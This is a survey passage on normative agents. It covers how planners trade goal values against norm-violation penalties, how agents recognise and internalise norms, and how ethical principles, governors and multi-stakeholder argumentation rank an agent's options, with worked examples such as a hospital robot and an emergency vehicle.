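Panagiotidi's early planner had a single goal. An agent with several goals may have to give one up, either because two goals conflict or because reaching both would violate an important norm. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, include this choice in planning. They define a planning problem by the facts that can change, the initial state, the actions, the goals and the norms.

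Actions take time and can overlap, but the agent can't start two at the same instant. Each goal has a value, and each norm has five parts: its modality (obligation or prohibition), the action that triggers it, the action it requires or forbids, a time limit and a penalty. For example, if the agent finds poison in the water, it must stop the supply within 2 units of time or incur a penalty of 10. Each time the triggering action occurs, it creates a separate instance of the norm.

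A sequence of actions counts as a plan if it meets these conditions:

1. The preconditions of each action hold from its start until its end.
2. No two conflicting actions overlap.
3. The sequence satisfies at least one goal.

The third condition rules out doing nothing, which would often be the easiest way to avoid violations. A plan may violate any norm. Its utility is the total value of the goals it satisfies minus the penalties for the norms it violates, and the agent chooses a plan with the highest utility.

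Shams and colleagues implemented this in Answer Set Programming (ASP), in which the programmer specifies what counts as a solution and a program called a solver finds the solutions. They proved that every solution corresponds to a valid plan, and vice versa.

Their example is an agent that plans a response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. The agent must not start building a shelter within 3 units of detecting a shock, with a penalty of 5, and the rule about poisoned water also applies. They present three plans:

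| Plan | Goals satisfied | Penalties | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital (25) | None | 25 |
| 2 | Hospital and camp (43) | Shelter ban violated twice (10) | 33 |
| 3 | Hospital and camp (43) | None | 43 |

The results for the camp depend on an inconsistency between the formal description and the program. In the formal description, the agent can build a shelter only if it has not detected a shock, but it can evacuate the area only after detecting one. Nothing in the description resets the detection, so the agent could never build the shelter. The program omits the condition about shocks, which makes the second and third plans possible.

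The agent can also avoid an obligation by not performing the action that triggers it. If it never tests the water for poison, it never has to stop the supply. A designer could prevent this by making the presence of poison the trigger, but the model handles only norms triggered by actions. The model also counts a goal as satisfied if its requirements hold together for a single moment, so the agent still earns 25 for a hospital that loses its water immediately afterwards.

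Anyone who reuses the code should also change how it adds up the goals' values. The code counts each distinct value only once, so two goals worth 25 each would contribute 25 instead of 50.

### A hospital robot with two errands

Shams and colleagues argue that an agent is sometimes better off violating a norm, but the best plan in their example complies with both norms. An invented problem shows what happens when compliance has a cost. A hospital robot has two goals:

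- Take a blood sample to the laboratory within 15 minutes (worth 12).
- Take medicine to ward 6 within 30 minutes (worth 20).

The robot's starting point, the laboratory and the ward are all 15 minutes apart by the staff corridor and 10 minutes apart by the visitors' corridor. Two norms apply:

- *Obligation.* After carrying blood, the robot must disinfect itself before it enters a ward. This takes 10 minutes. The penalty for a violation is 15.
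- *Prohibition.* The robot must not use the visitors' corridor. The penalty is 3 for each trip.

The robot considers three plans:

- **Plan A:** take only the medicine, by the staff corridor.
- **Plan B:** take the sample and then the medicine by the staff corridor, without disinfecting. This takes 30 minutes.
- **Plan C:** take the sample by the visitors' corridor, disinfect, and take the medicine by the visitors' corridor. This also takes 30 minutes.

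| Plan | Value of goals | Violations | Penalties | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 32 | 1 | 15 | 17 |
| C | 32 | 2 | 6 | 26 |

A robot that minimises violations chooses plan A and leaves the blood sample behind. One that maximises net utility chooses plan C, which has the most violations. If the hospital requires both errands, plan A is ruled out, and the robot that minimises violations chooses plan B. It then risks bringing infection into the ward, because it treats skipping disinfection as half as bad as making two trips along the wrong corridor.

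Counting violations therefore works best when the norms are about equally important or the designer has no reliable penalties. Maximizing net utility makes better use of penalties, but the result depends on their values. Plan A would be best if the penalty for each trip along the visitors' corridor were raised from 3 to more than 6, and plan B would be best if the penalty for entering the ward without disinfecting were lowered from 15 to less than 6. A hospital that never wants to risk entry without disinfection should make disinfection a fixed requirement, so that no combination of goals can outweigh it.

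### Graded penalties and emergencies

A planner can combine penalties with fixed requirements. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, do this for agents that have to reach a given goal. Their framework belongs to a line of work that includes APIA, an architecture for policy-aware agents that Meyer and Inclezan published in 2021. In 2023, Harders and Inclezan added three "behaviour modes", which determine how the agent ranks its plans. Tummala and Inclezan replace them with two modes that use penalties and time:

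| Mode | The agent first seeks | Then | Can it violate norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (2023) | The highest share of explicitly permitted actions | The shortest plan | No |
| Normal (2023) | The shortest plan | The highest share of explicitly permitted actions | No |
| Risky (2023) | The shortest plan | – | Yes |
| Non-emergency (2025) | The lowest penalty | The least time | Yes |
| Emergency (2025) | The least time | The lowest penalty | Yes |

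The older Risky mode treats all plans with the same number of steps as equal, whether they break one minor rule or several serious ones. It also ignores how long each step takes.

In the new framework, the designer writes norms in an existing policy language, to which Tummala and Inclezan added penalties. A program translates the norms into ASP. For each step of a possible plan, the solver works out which norms apply, taking exceptions and priorities into account. It adds a penalty for each norm the agent violates at that step, then ranks the plans by their total penalty and duration. Because every norm has a label, the output also shows which violations produced the total.

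Tummala and Inclezan tested the framework in two small domains. In the Rooms domain, an agent moves between nine rooms, some of them locked, on fire or contaminated. In the Traffic Norms domain, a self-driving car travels between 14 locations and chooses a speed for each road. Penalties in the traffic domain range from 1 to 3 points, with 3 points for violations such as entering a closed road or exceeding the speed limit by 20 mph or more.

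On one journey, the emergency agent enters a closed road and speeds on all four stretches. The trip takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 penalty points. The non-emergency agent takes a longer route and stops for a school bus, violating nothing but taking 67 units. However, the emergency plan does not seem to be the fastest. The car drives at 45 mph on two stretches and 85 mph on the others. Under the published rules, driving at 85 mph throughout would take only 20 units and incur the same 15 points, unless the domain limits speeds in a way the description omits.

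Both modes also rank penalties and time in a strict order. A non-emergency agent would accept any delay to avoid a single penalty point, while an emergency agent would accept any number of points to save one unit of time. Tummala and Inclezan suggest another mode in which the agent minimises penalties within a time limit. This would suit an agent that must arrive by a deadline but gains nothing by arriving earlier.

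To protect people, the new emergency agent rules out any plan that violates the norms on pedestrians and school buses, even in an emergency. In one test, people are crossing the road partway along the route. The older Risky agent drives on without stopping, while the emergency agent stops for them. But it approaches the crossing at 85 mph on a road with a limit of 25. Speeding can also kill people, yet it only incurs ordinary penalties, because a fixed requirement covers only the dangers its designer includes.

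### What makes planning slow

Tummala and Inclezan ran the tests on a computer with a 2.5 GHz processor and averaged each time over ten runs. The table gives the range across all scenarios and modes. In the Traffic domain, they also tested an improved version that ignores norms about actions the agent can't currently perform, such as stopping at a place when it is somewhere else.

| Test | 2023 framework | Penalty framework | Improved version |
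|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 14 scenarios | 2.3–3.4 s | 0.2–0.4 s | – |
| Traffic with 6 speeds, 10 scenarios | 0.6–1.8 s | 3.6–5.5 s | 2.6–3.4 s |
| Traffic with 11 speeds, 3 scenarios | 0.6–1.2 s | 12.6–18.6 s | 4.5–6.0 s |

The penalty framework is faster in the Rooms domain, probably because it doesn't have to calculate the share of permitted actions. It is slower in the traffic domain because it compares speeds that the older framework treats as equivalent. A route with six roads has 46,656 possible combinations of speeds if there are six speeds to choose from, and about 1.8 million if there are eleven. The solver doesn't have to try each combination separately, but it has far more to rule out. The scenarios with eleven speeds also have more obstacles, so the extra speeds may not account for the whole increase in running time.

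A more controlled test used the same ten traffic scenarios with six, seven and eight speeds. Going from six speeds to eight more than doubled the average planning time, which rose from 4.2 to 5.1 and then 9.0 seconds in non-emergency mode, and from 4.3 to 5.5 and then 9.8 seconds in emergency mode. Tummala and Inclezan say that non-emergency mode is more sensitive to the number of speeds, but in this test the average time increased slightly more in emergency mode.

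The length of the chosen plan had little visible effect on search time. In the Rooms domain, a ten-step plan took 0.29 seconds to find and one of the three-step plans took 0.37. This doesn't mean long plans are generally easy to find, because the solver may have to consider many longer plans before settling on a short one. None of these tests varied the number of norms, and the traffic policy has only 11 statements, so they don't show how well the framework would work with a full traffic code.

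Norms can add to a planner's work because it has to track which ones are active. Ten independent norms, each active or inactive, could multiply the number of possible situations by up to 1,024. Shams and colleagues criticise Panagiotidi's early planner for checking the agent's norms after every action, which they say makes planning computationally demanding. Their own program evaluates whole plans, but the programmer has to find a suitable maximum plan length by experiment. ν-BDI avoids most of this search by using prewritten plans from a library, so it can miss a better plan that nobody has written. N-2APL instead saves time by scheduling existing plans according to deadline and priority.

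### When the plan goes wrong

ν-BDI assumes that actions always succeed, and Shams and colleagues assume that the agent knows every available action and its effects. They also describe how an agent could make a new plan after an interruption, but their program does not do this.

For example, suppose the hospital robot follows plan C and finds the disinfecting machine at the laboratory out of order. It has already earned 12 for the sample and lost 3 for using the visitors' corridor. Its best remaining option is to take the medicine by the staff corridor without disinfecting, which adds 20 − 15 = 5. The total is 14, so plan A would have been better. If the machine is out of order with probability q, plan C has an expected utility of 26 − 12q, which is better than plan A as long as q is below 50%. A norm-aware Markov decision process can include this probability, but with the planners above,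 the designer has to predict whether the machine will work.

If the agent maximises net utility, the designer also has to measure goals and penalties on the same scale. Tummala and Inclezan avoid this because their agent must reach its goal whatever the penalty. They still have to decide how serious each violation is relative to the others. Their three-point scale is only an illustration, and in practice they would leave the penalties to experts in ethics and traffic regulation.

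## How does an agent recognise, accept and internalise a norm?

The planners in the last section start with a list of norms that a designer wrote for them. An agent that joins an open system may have no such list. Suppose a commuter moves to a new city and notices that nobody on its train sits in the front carriage. It goes through up to three steps before it treats this as long-standing residents might:

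1. *Recognition.* It comes to believe that a norm forbids sitting there and that the norm applies to it.
2. *Adoption.* It takes the norm as a reason to form a goal of its own, in this case to sit elsewhere.
3. *Internalisation.* It sits elsewhere without weighing fines, disapproval or other outside incentives.

An agent can stop after any of these steps. A fare-dodger who knows the rules has recognised the ticket norm but not adopted it. A passenger who buys tickets only because of the inspectors has adopted the norm but not internalised it.

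### From a belief to a goal

In a 1999 paper on autonomous norm acceptance, Rosaria Conte, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum described how an agent recognises and accepts a norm. In their account, the agent must first believe that something is a norm and that the norm concerns it. It then adopts the norm only if doing so serves one of its own goals, such as avoiding a fine or gaining approval. Two agents can therefore recognise the same norm and respond to it differently.

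Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing "Norms". Norm Internalization and Processing*, argued that norms are meant to give people new goals as well as to remove or permit options. For example, a passenger who learns of a duty to give up a seat to someone on crutches may acquire a goal that had not occurred to them.

Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, divide an agent's belief about a norm into three parts: that it exists, that it applies to a group including the agent, and that others reward compliance or punish violations. An agent needs the first two to comply. The third concerns enforcement, which supports the norm but does not define it.

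When an agent adopts a norm, the resulting goal lasts only as long as the belief behind it. Andrighetto and colleagues compare the goal to a plan to sunbathe tomorrow, which a person drops when they learn it will rain. An agent that adopted a norm to avoid punishment drops the goal when it no longer expects punishment. Once an agent has internalised the norm, the goal depends only on the agent's belief that the norm exists.

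### How EMIL-A recognises a norm

EMIL-A, named after the research project "Emergence in the Loop", is a BDI-style architecture for agents that can discover norms. *On the Immergence of Norms* (Andrighetto, Campenni and colleagues, 2007) introduced it and used "immergence" for the process by which a norm in society takes hold in an individual mind. *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds* (Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì, 2009) defines norms as prescriptive commands that agents recognise, represent and reason about, so a regular pattern of behaviour alone does not count as a norm.

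The part of EMIL-A that recognises norms works roughly as follows:

1. The agent observes an act or receives a message. A message may state a fact, make a request, say what somebody must do, or judge an action as right or wrong.
2. A statement of duty ("you must not sit there") or a judgement ("sitting there is rude") creates a candidate norm in the agent's working memory.
3. Further acts and messages that agree with the candidate count as support. When the support reaches a threshold, the candidate becomes a normative belief.
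4. If too little support arrives in time, the agent forgets the candidate.

The commuter could therefore see an empty front carriage every day for a year without forming a normative belief. If another passenger then tells it not to sit there, the empty seats start to count as evidence. This makes the agent less likely to mistake a habit for a norm, but it will miss any norm that people follow but never mention.

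After recognising a norm, the agent forms a goal to comply and compares that goal with its others. It may still choose to violate the norm.

### Watching for sanctions

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) distinguishes three ways an agent can learn norms: from being sanctioned, from watching other agents, and from asking or being told. Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu, Stephen Cranefield and others developed a method for learning norms by watching. When one agent scolds or fines another, the observer assumes that somebody has broken a norm and looks at what happened just before.

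To find a prohibition, the observer counts how often each event comes before a sanction. To find an obligation, it looks for a missing event. In a restaurant, for example, waiters might scold diners who order, eat, pay and leave, but not those who also tip. Tipping then becomes a candidate obligation.

The observer also has to consider the diners who were not scolded. If all ten scolded diners drank water but nearly everybody else did too, drinking water does not explain the sanctions.

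This method needs violations to learn from. Oren and Meneguzzi point out that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to use when most agents comply.

### Looking for the option that nobody takes

Oren and Meneguzzi's method identifies norms from compliant behaviour. The observer knows which plans the other agents could use. It works out an agent's goal, then compares the agent's plan with other plans that would achieve the same goal.

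In their example, travellers from Aberdeen to Paris must not pass through London. Suppose they can change planes in London, Amsterdam or Dublin:

1. The observer sees a traveller change in Amsterdam. It lists Amsterdam as a possible obligation and concludes that no norm forbids it.
2. Its planner finds the routes through London and Dublin. The first traveller avoided both, so it lists both as possible prohibitions.
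3. A second traveller changes in Dublin. This rules out a ban on Dublin and an obligation to go through Amsterdam.
4. London remains a possible prohibition.

The basic version assumes that nobody violates norms, so a single traveller passing through London would permanently rule out a prohibition on going there. An extended version counts the evidence for and against a prohibition. If 18 travellers avoid London and two pass through it, the ratio is 9 to 1, and the observer infers a prohibition if this ratio exceeds a threshold that the designer sets.

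The algorithm printed in the extended version counts evidence for an obligation but never evidence against it, so one stop in Amsterdam can be enough to suggest an obligation to go there. An implementation should also count each trip that could have gone through Amsterdam but did not.

Oren and Meneguzzi report an unpublished test in which a new driver watched others on a simulated road network. The new driver identified the norms when every driver complied, but inferred many false obligations when it had seen only a few trips. The test used a simpler form of norm than the published method. Oren and Meneguzzi left a detailed evaluation to future work.

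### A Bayesian update from a detour

In 2016, Cranefield, Meneguzzi, Oren and Savarimuthu proposed a Bayesian method for learning norms from both compliance and violations. The agent gives each possible norm a probability, then revises it according to how likely each observation would be with and without the norm.

For example, suppose there is a courtyard between the station and the commuter's office. The commuter sees a passenger walk around it, although the path through it is shorter. It starts with a 10% belief that a norm forbids crossing the courtyard, and makes these assumptions:

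| What a passenger does | If a norm forbids crossing | If no norm forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Walks around | 90% | 20% |
| Crosses and gets a reprimand | 5% | 0.8% |
| Crosses without a reprimand | 5% | 79.2% |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prohibition after one detour is:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 33%

A second passenger's detour raises the probability of a norm to 69%, and a third's raises it to 91%. If a fourth passenger crosses and is not reprimanded, the probability falls to 39%. If the passenger is reprimanded, it rises to 98%, because a reprimand is much more likely if there is a norm. The commuter can therefore learn about the norm from violations as well as from compliance.

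### Is it a norm or a habit?

The passengers might walk around the courtyard to pass a bakery. If 80% of them would do so without a norm, one detour raises the commuter's belief that a norm exists from 10% to only 11%, and ten detours raise it to 27%. But if the commuter does not know about the bakery and still assumes that only 20% would take the detour without a norm, ten detours will make it almost certain of a norm that may not exist. It would also be overconfident if it saw the same person ten times and counted each walk as independent evidence.

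Each method uses different evidence to separate norms from habits:

| Method | Evidence for a norm | When it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| EMIL-A | Somebody states a duty or judges an action | People follow the norm silently, or the speaker is mistaken |
| Counting sanctions | Others react to a violation | Everyone complies, or nobody enforces the norm |
| Plan recognition | Agents avoid an option that would achieve their goal | The option is slow, expensive or unpleasant |
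| Bayesian inference | The behaviour is more likely with the norm than without it | The agent misjudges what people would do without the norm |

Plan recognition is especially likely to confuse the two. It treats every route to a goal as equally attractive, so it may infer a prohibition when travellers avoid London because of the fares. It may also infer an obligation when agents have no alternative, as when every traveller to Paris arrives in Paris. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that some of the obligations it finds may be informal conventions or simply the best option available. They planned to account for the costs of actions and combine their method with evidence from sanctions.

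That combination seems promising because people usually react differently to a broken norm than to a broken habit. The commuter could test this by sitting in the front carriage and seeing whether anybody objects, but would risk a fine.

The effect of a mistake depends on how the agent acts on its belief. If it wrongly concludes that it must avoid the front carriage, sitting elsewhere does little harm. But if it also starts to reprimand passengers who sit there, it may create the norm it had wrongly inferred.

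Knowing a norm is of limited use if the agent cannot tell when an exception applies, and more recent work has looked at such exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* reviews norm mining methods, which extract norms from data. It also presents an algorithm that learns the reasons for and against applying a norm in a given situation, for use by an agent's advisors.

### Accepting a norm that fits

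An agent that has recognised a norm can decide whether to accept it by checking whether it fits with what the agent already wants and does. Tufiş and Ganascia distinguish the norms their agent knows to be in force from the norm instances that currently apply to it. If a new instance is consistent with the agent's other active norms and its intentions, an obligation becomes a desire to achieve something and a prohibition becomes a desire to avoid it. If the instance conflicts with any of these, the agent compares the consequences, as described earlier.

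Tufiş and Ganascia call this step internalisation, but it is closer to adoption in the sense used here. They avoid the problem of recognition by assuming that every norm arrives in a message from a trusted authority.

Coherence-driven agents use a graded test instead of a yes-or-no one. Sindhu Joseph, Carles Sierra and others published one such design in 2010, based on the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence. Like the early version of n-BDI, the agent divides a graph of its beliefs, goals and norms into accepted and rejected sets to maximise the total weight of the links it satisfies. It satisfies a positive link by putting both items in the same set, and a negative link by separating them.

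Suppose the commuter learns that the front carriage is reserved for wheelchair users. It already accepts two goals, being considerate and being punctual. The norm supports the first with a weight of 0.6 and conflicts with the second with a weight of 0.4, because the front carriage stops nearest the exit:

- If the agent accepts the norm, it satisfies the positive link and scores 0.6.
- If it rejects the norm, it satisfies the negative link and scores 0.4.

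It therefore accepts the norm. If the conflict with punctuality had a weight of 0.7, it would reject it.

A coherence test helps an agent avoid taking on commitments that it will soon abandon. It is less suitable for norms that exist because agents' goals cause harm. A speed limit fits badly with the goals of a driver that cares only about speed, although the limit is meant for such drivers.

### How EMIL-I-A internalises a norm

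Andrighetto and colleagues suggest several reasons why people internalise norms. A new norm may fit with norms they already hold. Following it may bring an unexpected benefit, as when someone who stops smoking finds that food tastes better. People may also internalise a norm if they often have to act on it quickly, are tired of repeating the same calculation, or if the norm seems important in their group.

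EMIL-I-A, an extension of EMIL-A, implements the last two. Its measure of importance is salience, a number from 0 to 1 that the agent updates from what it does and observes:

| Cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent itself complies | +0.99 |
| The agent itself violates the norm | −0.99 |
| Another agent complies | +0.33 |
| Another agent violates the norm without punishment | −0.66 |
| The agent sees or receives a punishment without an explanation | +0.33 |
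| The agent sees or receives a punishment that refers to the norm, or a reminder of the norm | +0.99 |

One unpunished violation cancels out two acts of compliance by others. A punishment that refers to the norm counts three times as much as one that only imposes a cost. Punishments and reminders count only if the enforcer also complies with the norm.

(Andrighetto and colleagues write that the agent rescales the total to between 0 and 1 and adds it to the salience. Taken literally, this would mean that salience could never fall. It does fall in their experiments, so the program must handle negative totals differently.)

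An agent internalises the norm when two conditions hold:

1. The norm's salience is above a threshold.
2. The agent has compared the costs and benefits of complying a certain number of times, and has always reached the same decision.

Once an agent has internalised a norm, it complies automatically but keeps updating the norm's salience. If salience falls too far, the agent goes back to weighing the advantages and disadvantages of complying. The agent no longer considers its own risk of punishment, but sanctions still matter in the long term because unpunished violations by others gradually lower the norm's salience and can undo the internalisation.

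### What happened when punishment stopped

Andrighetto and colleagues tested EMIL-I-A with 100 agents that repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The norm was to cooperate. After each game, an agent could give up 1 unit to reduce a defector's payoff by 4.

Ten agents were educators, which knew the norm from the start and sent messages about it. The others were internalisers or "strategic" agents, which knew nothing about norms and learned which action benefited them most. Before internalising the norm, an internaliser defected if it estimated the chance of punishment at 30% or less. (The article's formula for this estimate would instead produce the chance of escaping punishment.) The researchers varied the mix of agents and averaged the results over 25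 runs.

In one experiment, punishment became impossible after step 600, about when the internalisers had internalised the norm. Cooperation remained stable in populations with many internalisers but not in those with few. When there were more strategic agents, more of them defected, which lowered the norm's salience and led the internalisers to start calculating again. A gradual decline in punishment had similar effects. Populations with more internalisers also needed fewer punishments, which reduced losses for both punishers and defectors.

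These experiments do not isolate the effect of internalisation, because every additional internaliser replaced a strategic agent and so left fewer agents inclined to exploit the others. A clearer test would replace internalisers with agents that know the norm but always calculate whether to follow it. The researchers included such calculating agents in some runs, with the number of internalisers fixed at ten, and the calculating agents defected once the perceived risk of punishment fell below 30%. This fits the claim that internalisation delays a collapse, but it also follows directly from the rule the researchers gave those agents.

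EMIL-I-A's designers later tested it in a more complex setting, a simulated market where 50 agents offered each other web services. Two norms competed: always share a service, or share only if the quality will be high. The internalisers switched between the norms when the services' capacity or the users' demands changed. The percentage of successful transactions rose with the proportion of internalisers, compared with agents that only learned from payoffs. If no agent knew the norms at the start, no agent ever recognised them, but it was enough for 10% of the agents to know them.

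### How norms spread and fade

The steps inside individual agents contribute to the life cycle of the norm in society. The life cycle of a norm instance is narrower, covering only one application of the norm. Hollander and Wu (2011), in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems*, use "potential norm" to mean a rule that one agent associates with a particular context. An authority may create it, or it may grow out of regular behaviour that agents come to regard as correct. It spreads through learning and enforcement, and becomes a societal norm once enough of the population has adopted it. There is no general figure for "enough", and a subgroup may reject the norm or have its own.

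At first, agents enforce the norm on each other through sanctions. Once they have internalised it, they enforce it mostly on themselves, through their own internal mechanisms. They may also defend the norm against others, so Andrighetto and colleagues expect internalisation to help a norm spread.

A society of agents must also be able to abandon norms. Hollander and Wu note that artificial systems often leave out how norms change over time, and that deviant behaviour can supply alternative rules for a society to use later. Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that a population of only internalisers would not be ideal, because it needs some agents that still respond to incentives and can break the habit of automatic compliance when a norm is no longer useful.

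## How are ethical principles added to norm-aware agents?

An agent that has internalised a norm follows it automatically, even when this does harm. Some designers therefore give agents ethical principles, which are general standards such as "do not endanger people". A principle can rank an agent's options when every option breaks some norm, and it can also be a reason against the norm itself. *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) gives the example of a starving orphan who steals an apple from a supermarket. The theft breaks a moral rule, but some philosophers consider it acceptable. PAVE's legitimacy test is a similar check, applied to one violation at a time.

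### Choosing the least serious breach

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) adds a ranking of principles to a BDI agent that makes the highest-level decisions in an autonomous system, such as an unmanned vehicle. The designer gives the agent this ranking as an ethical policy, which *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes as a total order on a finite set of principles, each written as a logical formula. If every available plan breaks a principle, the agent chooses the plan whose worst breach is least serious.

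For an invented example, suppose an unmanned aircraft loses engine power and can reach only three landing sites. Its policy lists three principles, with the most important first:

1. Do not endanger people.
2. Do not damage property.
3. Do not enter closed airspace.

| Landing site | Principles the agent believes it would break | Worst breach |
|---|---|---|
| Playing field during a match | 1 | Endangering people |
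| Busy road | 1 and 2 | Endangering people |
| Greenhouses beyond an army base | 2 and 3 | Damaging property |

The agent lands on the greenhouses. An agent that counted violations, as ν-BDI does when the weights are equal, would prefer to land on the playing field, because that breaks only one principle.

Dennis and colleagues then verified the agent by model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a system within a defined model. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), by Dennis, Fisher and Alan Winfield, summarises the results. The agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one. If all its plans are unethical, it chooses the least unethical.

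In the aircraft example, choosing a site could break any combination of the three principles, which gives 8 possibilities per site and 8³ = 512 for the three sites together. A model checker could check all 512 and confirm that the agent never picks a site when another site's worst breach is less serious. Ordinary testing would cover only the cases someone thought to try.

The guarantee depends on the agent's beliefs. If the aircraft wrongly believes the playing field is empty, it will land among the players, and the proof will still be correct. Like the strict rankings in earlier designs, the policy also doesn't account for amounts and probabilities, although the designer could specify how large a risk counts as endangering people.

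### Governors that check the agent's plans

The ranking can also go in a separate component, called an ethical governor, which examines the agent's options before it acts. The roboticist Ronald Arkin introduced the idea. His governor prohibits any plan that violates an ethical constraint. A governor that only prohibits plans would not help the aircraft, because it would reject all three landing sites.

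Winfield's group built a governor that uses a "consequence engine" to simulate the likely results of each possible action, then selects one using a set of safety and ethical rules. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield point out that nobody can be certain such a governor selects the most ethical option unless it is verified. They developed a language for programming consequence engines as agents, used it to rewrite a version of an earlier case study, and checked the result with AJPF, a model checker for agent programs.

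Engineers can verify or replace a separate governor without rewriting the rest of the agent. But the governor can only choose among the options it receives. If the aircraft's planner never proposed the greenhouses, the governor would have to choose between the playing field and the road.

### Judging one's own actions and those of others

Cointe and colleagues wanted agents to judge each other as well as themselves, for example when deciding whom to work with. Their process has four stages:

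1. *Awareness.* The agent updates its beliefs and desires.
2. *Evaluation.* It works out which actions it wants to perform and which it can perform.
3. *Goodness.* It uses moral values and rules to decide which actions are moral. A value such as generosity is linked to actions that support it, such as giving to a poor agent. A rule then attaches a judgement to an action or a value, as in "killing a human is immoral".
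4. *Rightness.* It tests each action against several ethical principles and uses a ranking of the principles to choose.

A case based on Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant illustrates the last stage. Agent A is hiding in B's house from C, who wants to kill A and threatens to kill B for not cooperating. B has moral rules against lying and in favour of preventing murder, and it wants to avoid trouble with C. B considers three principles. P1 allows any possible action that a desire or moral rule supports. P2 rules out any action that a moral rule forbids. P3 is the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes allows an action with a bad side effect if the agent doesn't intend that effect or use it as a means.

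| Action | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell C the truth | Satisfied | Broken | Satisfied |
| Lie | Satisfied | Broken | Broken |
| Refuse to answer | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

B ranks P3 first, then P2, then P1. Both telling the truth and refusing to answer satisfy P3, so B uses P2 to break the tie and refuses.

This example shows little about the ranking, because refusing satisfies every principle and would win under any order. If B had to answer, telling the truth would beat lying under any order, because it satisfies every principle that lying does and P3 as well. B would then reveal A's hiding place to the killer. The table also doesn't record how serious a breach is, so lying and helping a murderer count as equal breaches of P2.

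Cointe and colleagues also wrote a small program in Answer Set Programming about Robin Hood, who can give to, court, tax or steal from other agents, or wait. He wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, but his moral rules favour giving to the poor. No available action is both moral and desired, so he turns to his next principle, which favours moral duty, and gives money to Paul, the only agent he believes to be poor. If the principle after that, which favours desire, came first of the two, courting Marian and robbing either of two rich agents would tie as the best options, ahead of giving to Paul.

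To judge another agent, Robin Hood compares its action with what his own process recommends. He can do this with different amounts of information:

- *Blind judgement.* Little John gives money to Peter, whom Robin Hood believes to be rich. Robin Hood would not have done this, so he judges Little John unethical.
- *Partially informed judgement.* Robin Hood uses Little John's beliefs, according to which Peter is poor and Paul is rich. He now judges the same gift ethical.
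- *Fully informed judgement.* He uses all of Little John's beliefs, desires, rules and principles, and so reproduces Little John's own reasoning.

Blind judgement is very strict in this program. Giving to Paul is the only action that Robin Hood's process recommends, so he would judge Little John unethical even for waiting. This would be a poor basis for trust. In the later paper *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents use such judgements to form an image of how ethically others behave, which can then guide cooperation.

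The Robin Hood program shows that the process can run but does not test how well agents behave. The programmers supplied the agents' beliefs directly, and the principles were deliberately naive. Cointe and colleagues planned to try the design with real codes of conduct in medicine and finance, and to measure how far an action falls short of being right.

### Combining the views of several stakeholders

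An agent built by one designer may still have to satisfy several parties. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a design that represents each party by an "avatar" with its own norms and uses argumentation to find an agreement among them.

Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal where the family lives. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. It constructs five arguments:

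| Argument | Source | Content | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | This is bad behaviour, so alert the parents. Once they know, don't alert the police. | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | Law | This is illegal behaviour, so alert the police. | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | Do good to customers, so don't report them to the police unless the law requires it. | Good to consumers, privacy |
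| D | Teenager | If the smoking is for a medical purpose, it does not follow that it is illegal. | – |
| E | Observation | The smoking is recreational. | – |

The home then takes these steps:

1. It finds the attacks. B conflicts with A and C. D attacks the step in B from smoking to illegality, and E attacks D.
2. It finds the preferred extensions, the self-defending sets of arguments that also appear in some methods for resolving norm conflicts. Here there are two: {B, E}, which favours alerting the police, and {A, C, E}, which opposes it.
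3. It compares the values behind each set. The researchers assume the order legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health.

Liao and colleagues offer two ways to compare the values. When the values are fully ranked, as here, their "democratic" principle amounts to comparing the highest value in each set. Legality outranks responsibility, so the home alerts the police. Their "elitist" principle amounts to comparing the lowest values. Health is the lowest in both sets, so the sets tie.

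The four lower-ranked values on the parents' and manufacturer's side therefore have no influence under the democratic principle. If responsibility ranked above legality, the home would leave the matter to the parents. If the smoking were medical, E would disappear and D would defeat B, so the home would not alert the police under any ranking.

The home can use the same graph to explain its decision. It alerts the police because of B, and it can list the objections to B and show why it rejected each one. Liao and colleagues consider this kind of explanation more useful to ordinary people than a formal proof.

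### Ranking stakeholders only when necessary

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, removed the fixed order of values. The new version looks for an agreement at four levels, and can stop at the first one where no obligations conflict:

1. It considers each stakeholder's arguments separately.
2. It puts all the arguments into one graph.
3. It combines the norms themselves, so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
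4. It applies its own rules about which stakeholder takes priority in the current situation.

One example is a smart speaker that overhears evidence of a critical danger to society. The user's norms call for protecting privacy but also for reporting such a danger. The manufacturer's norms call for collecting data without permission when there is a danger, and the law requires the speaker to comply with it.

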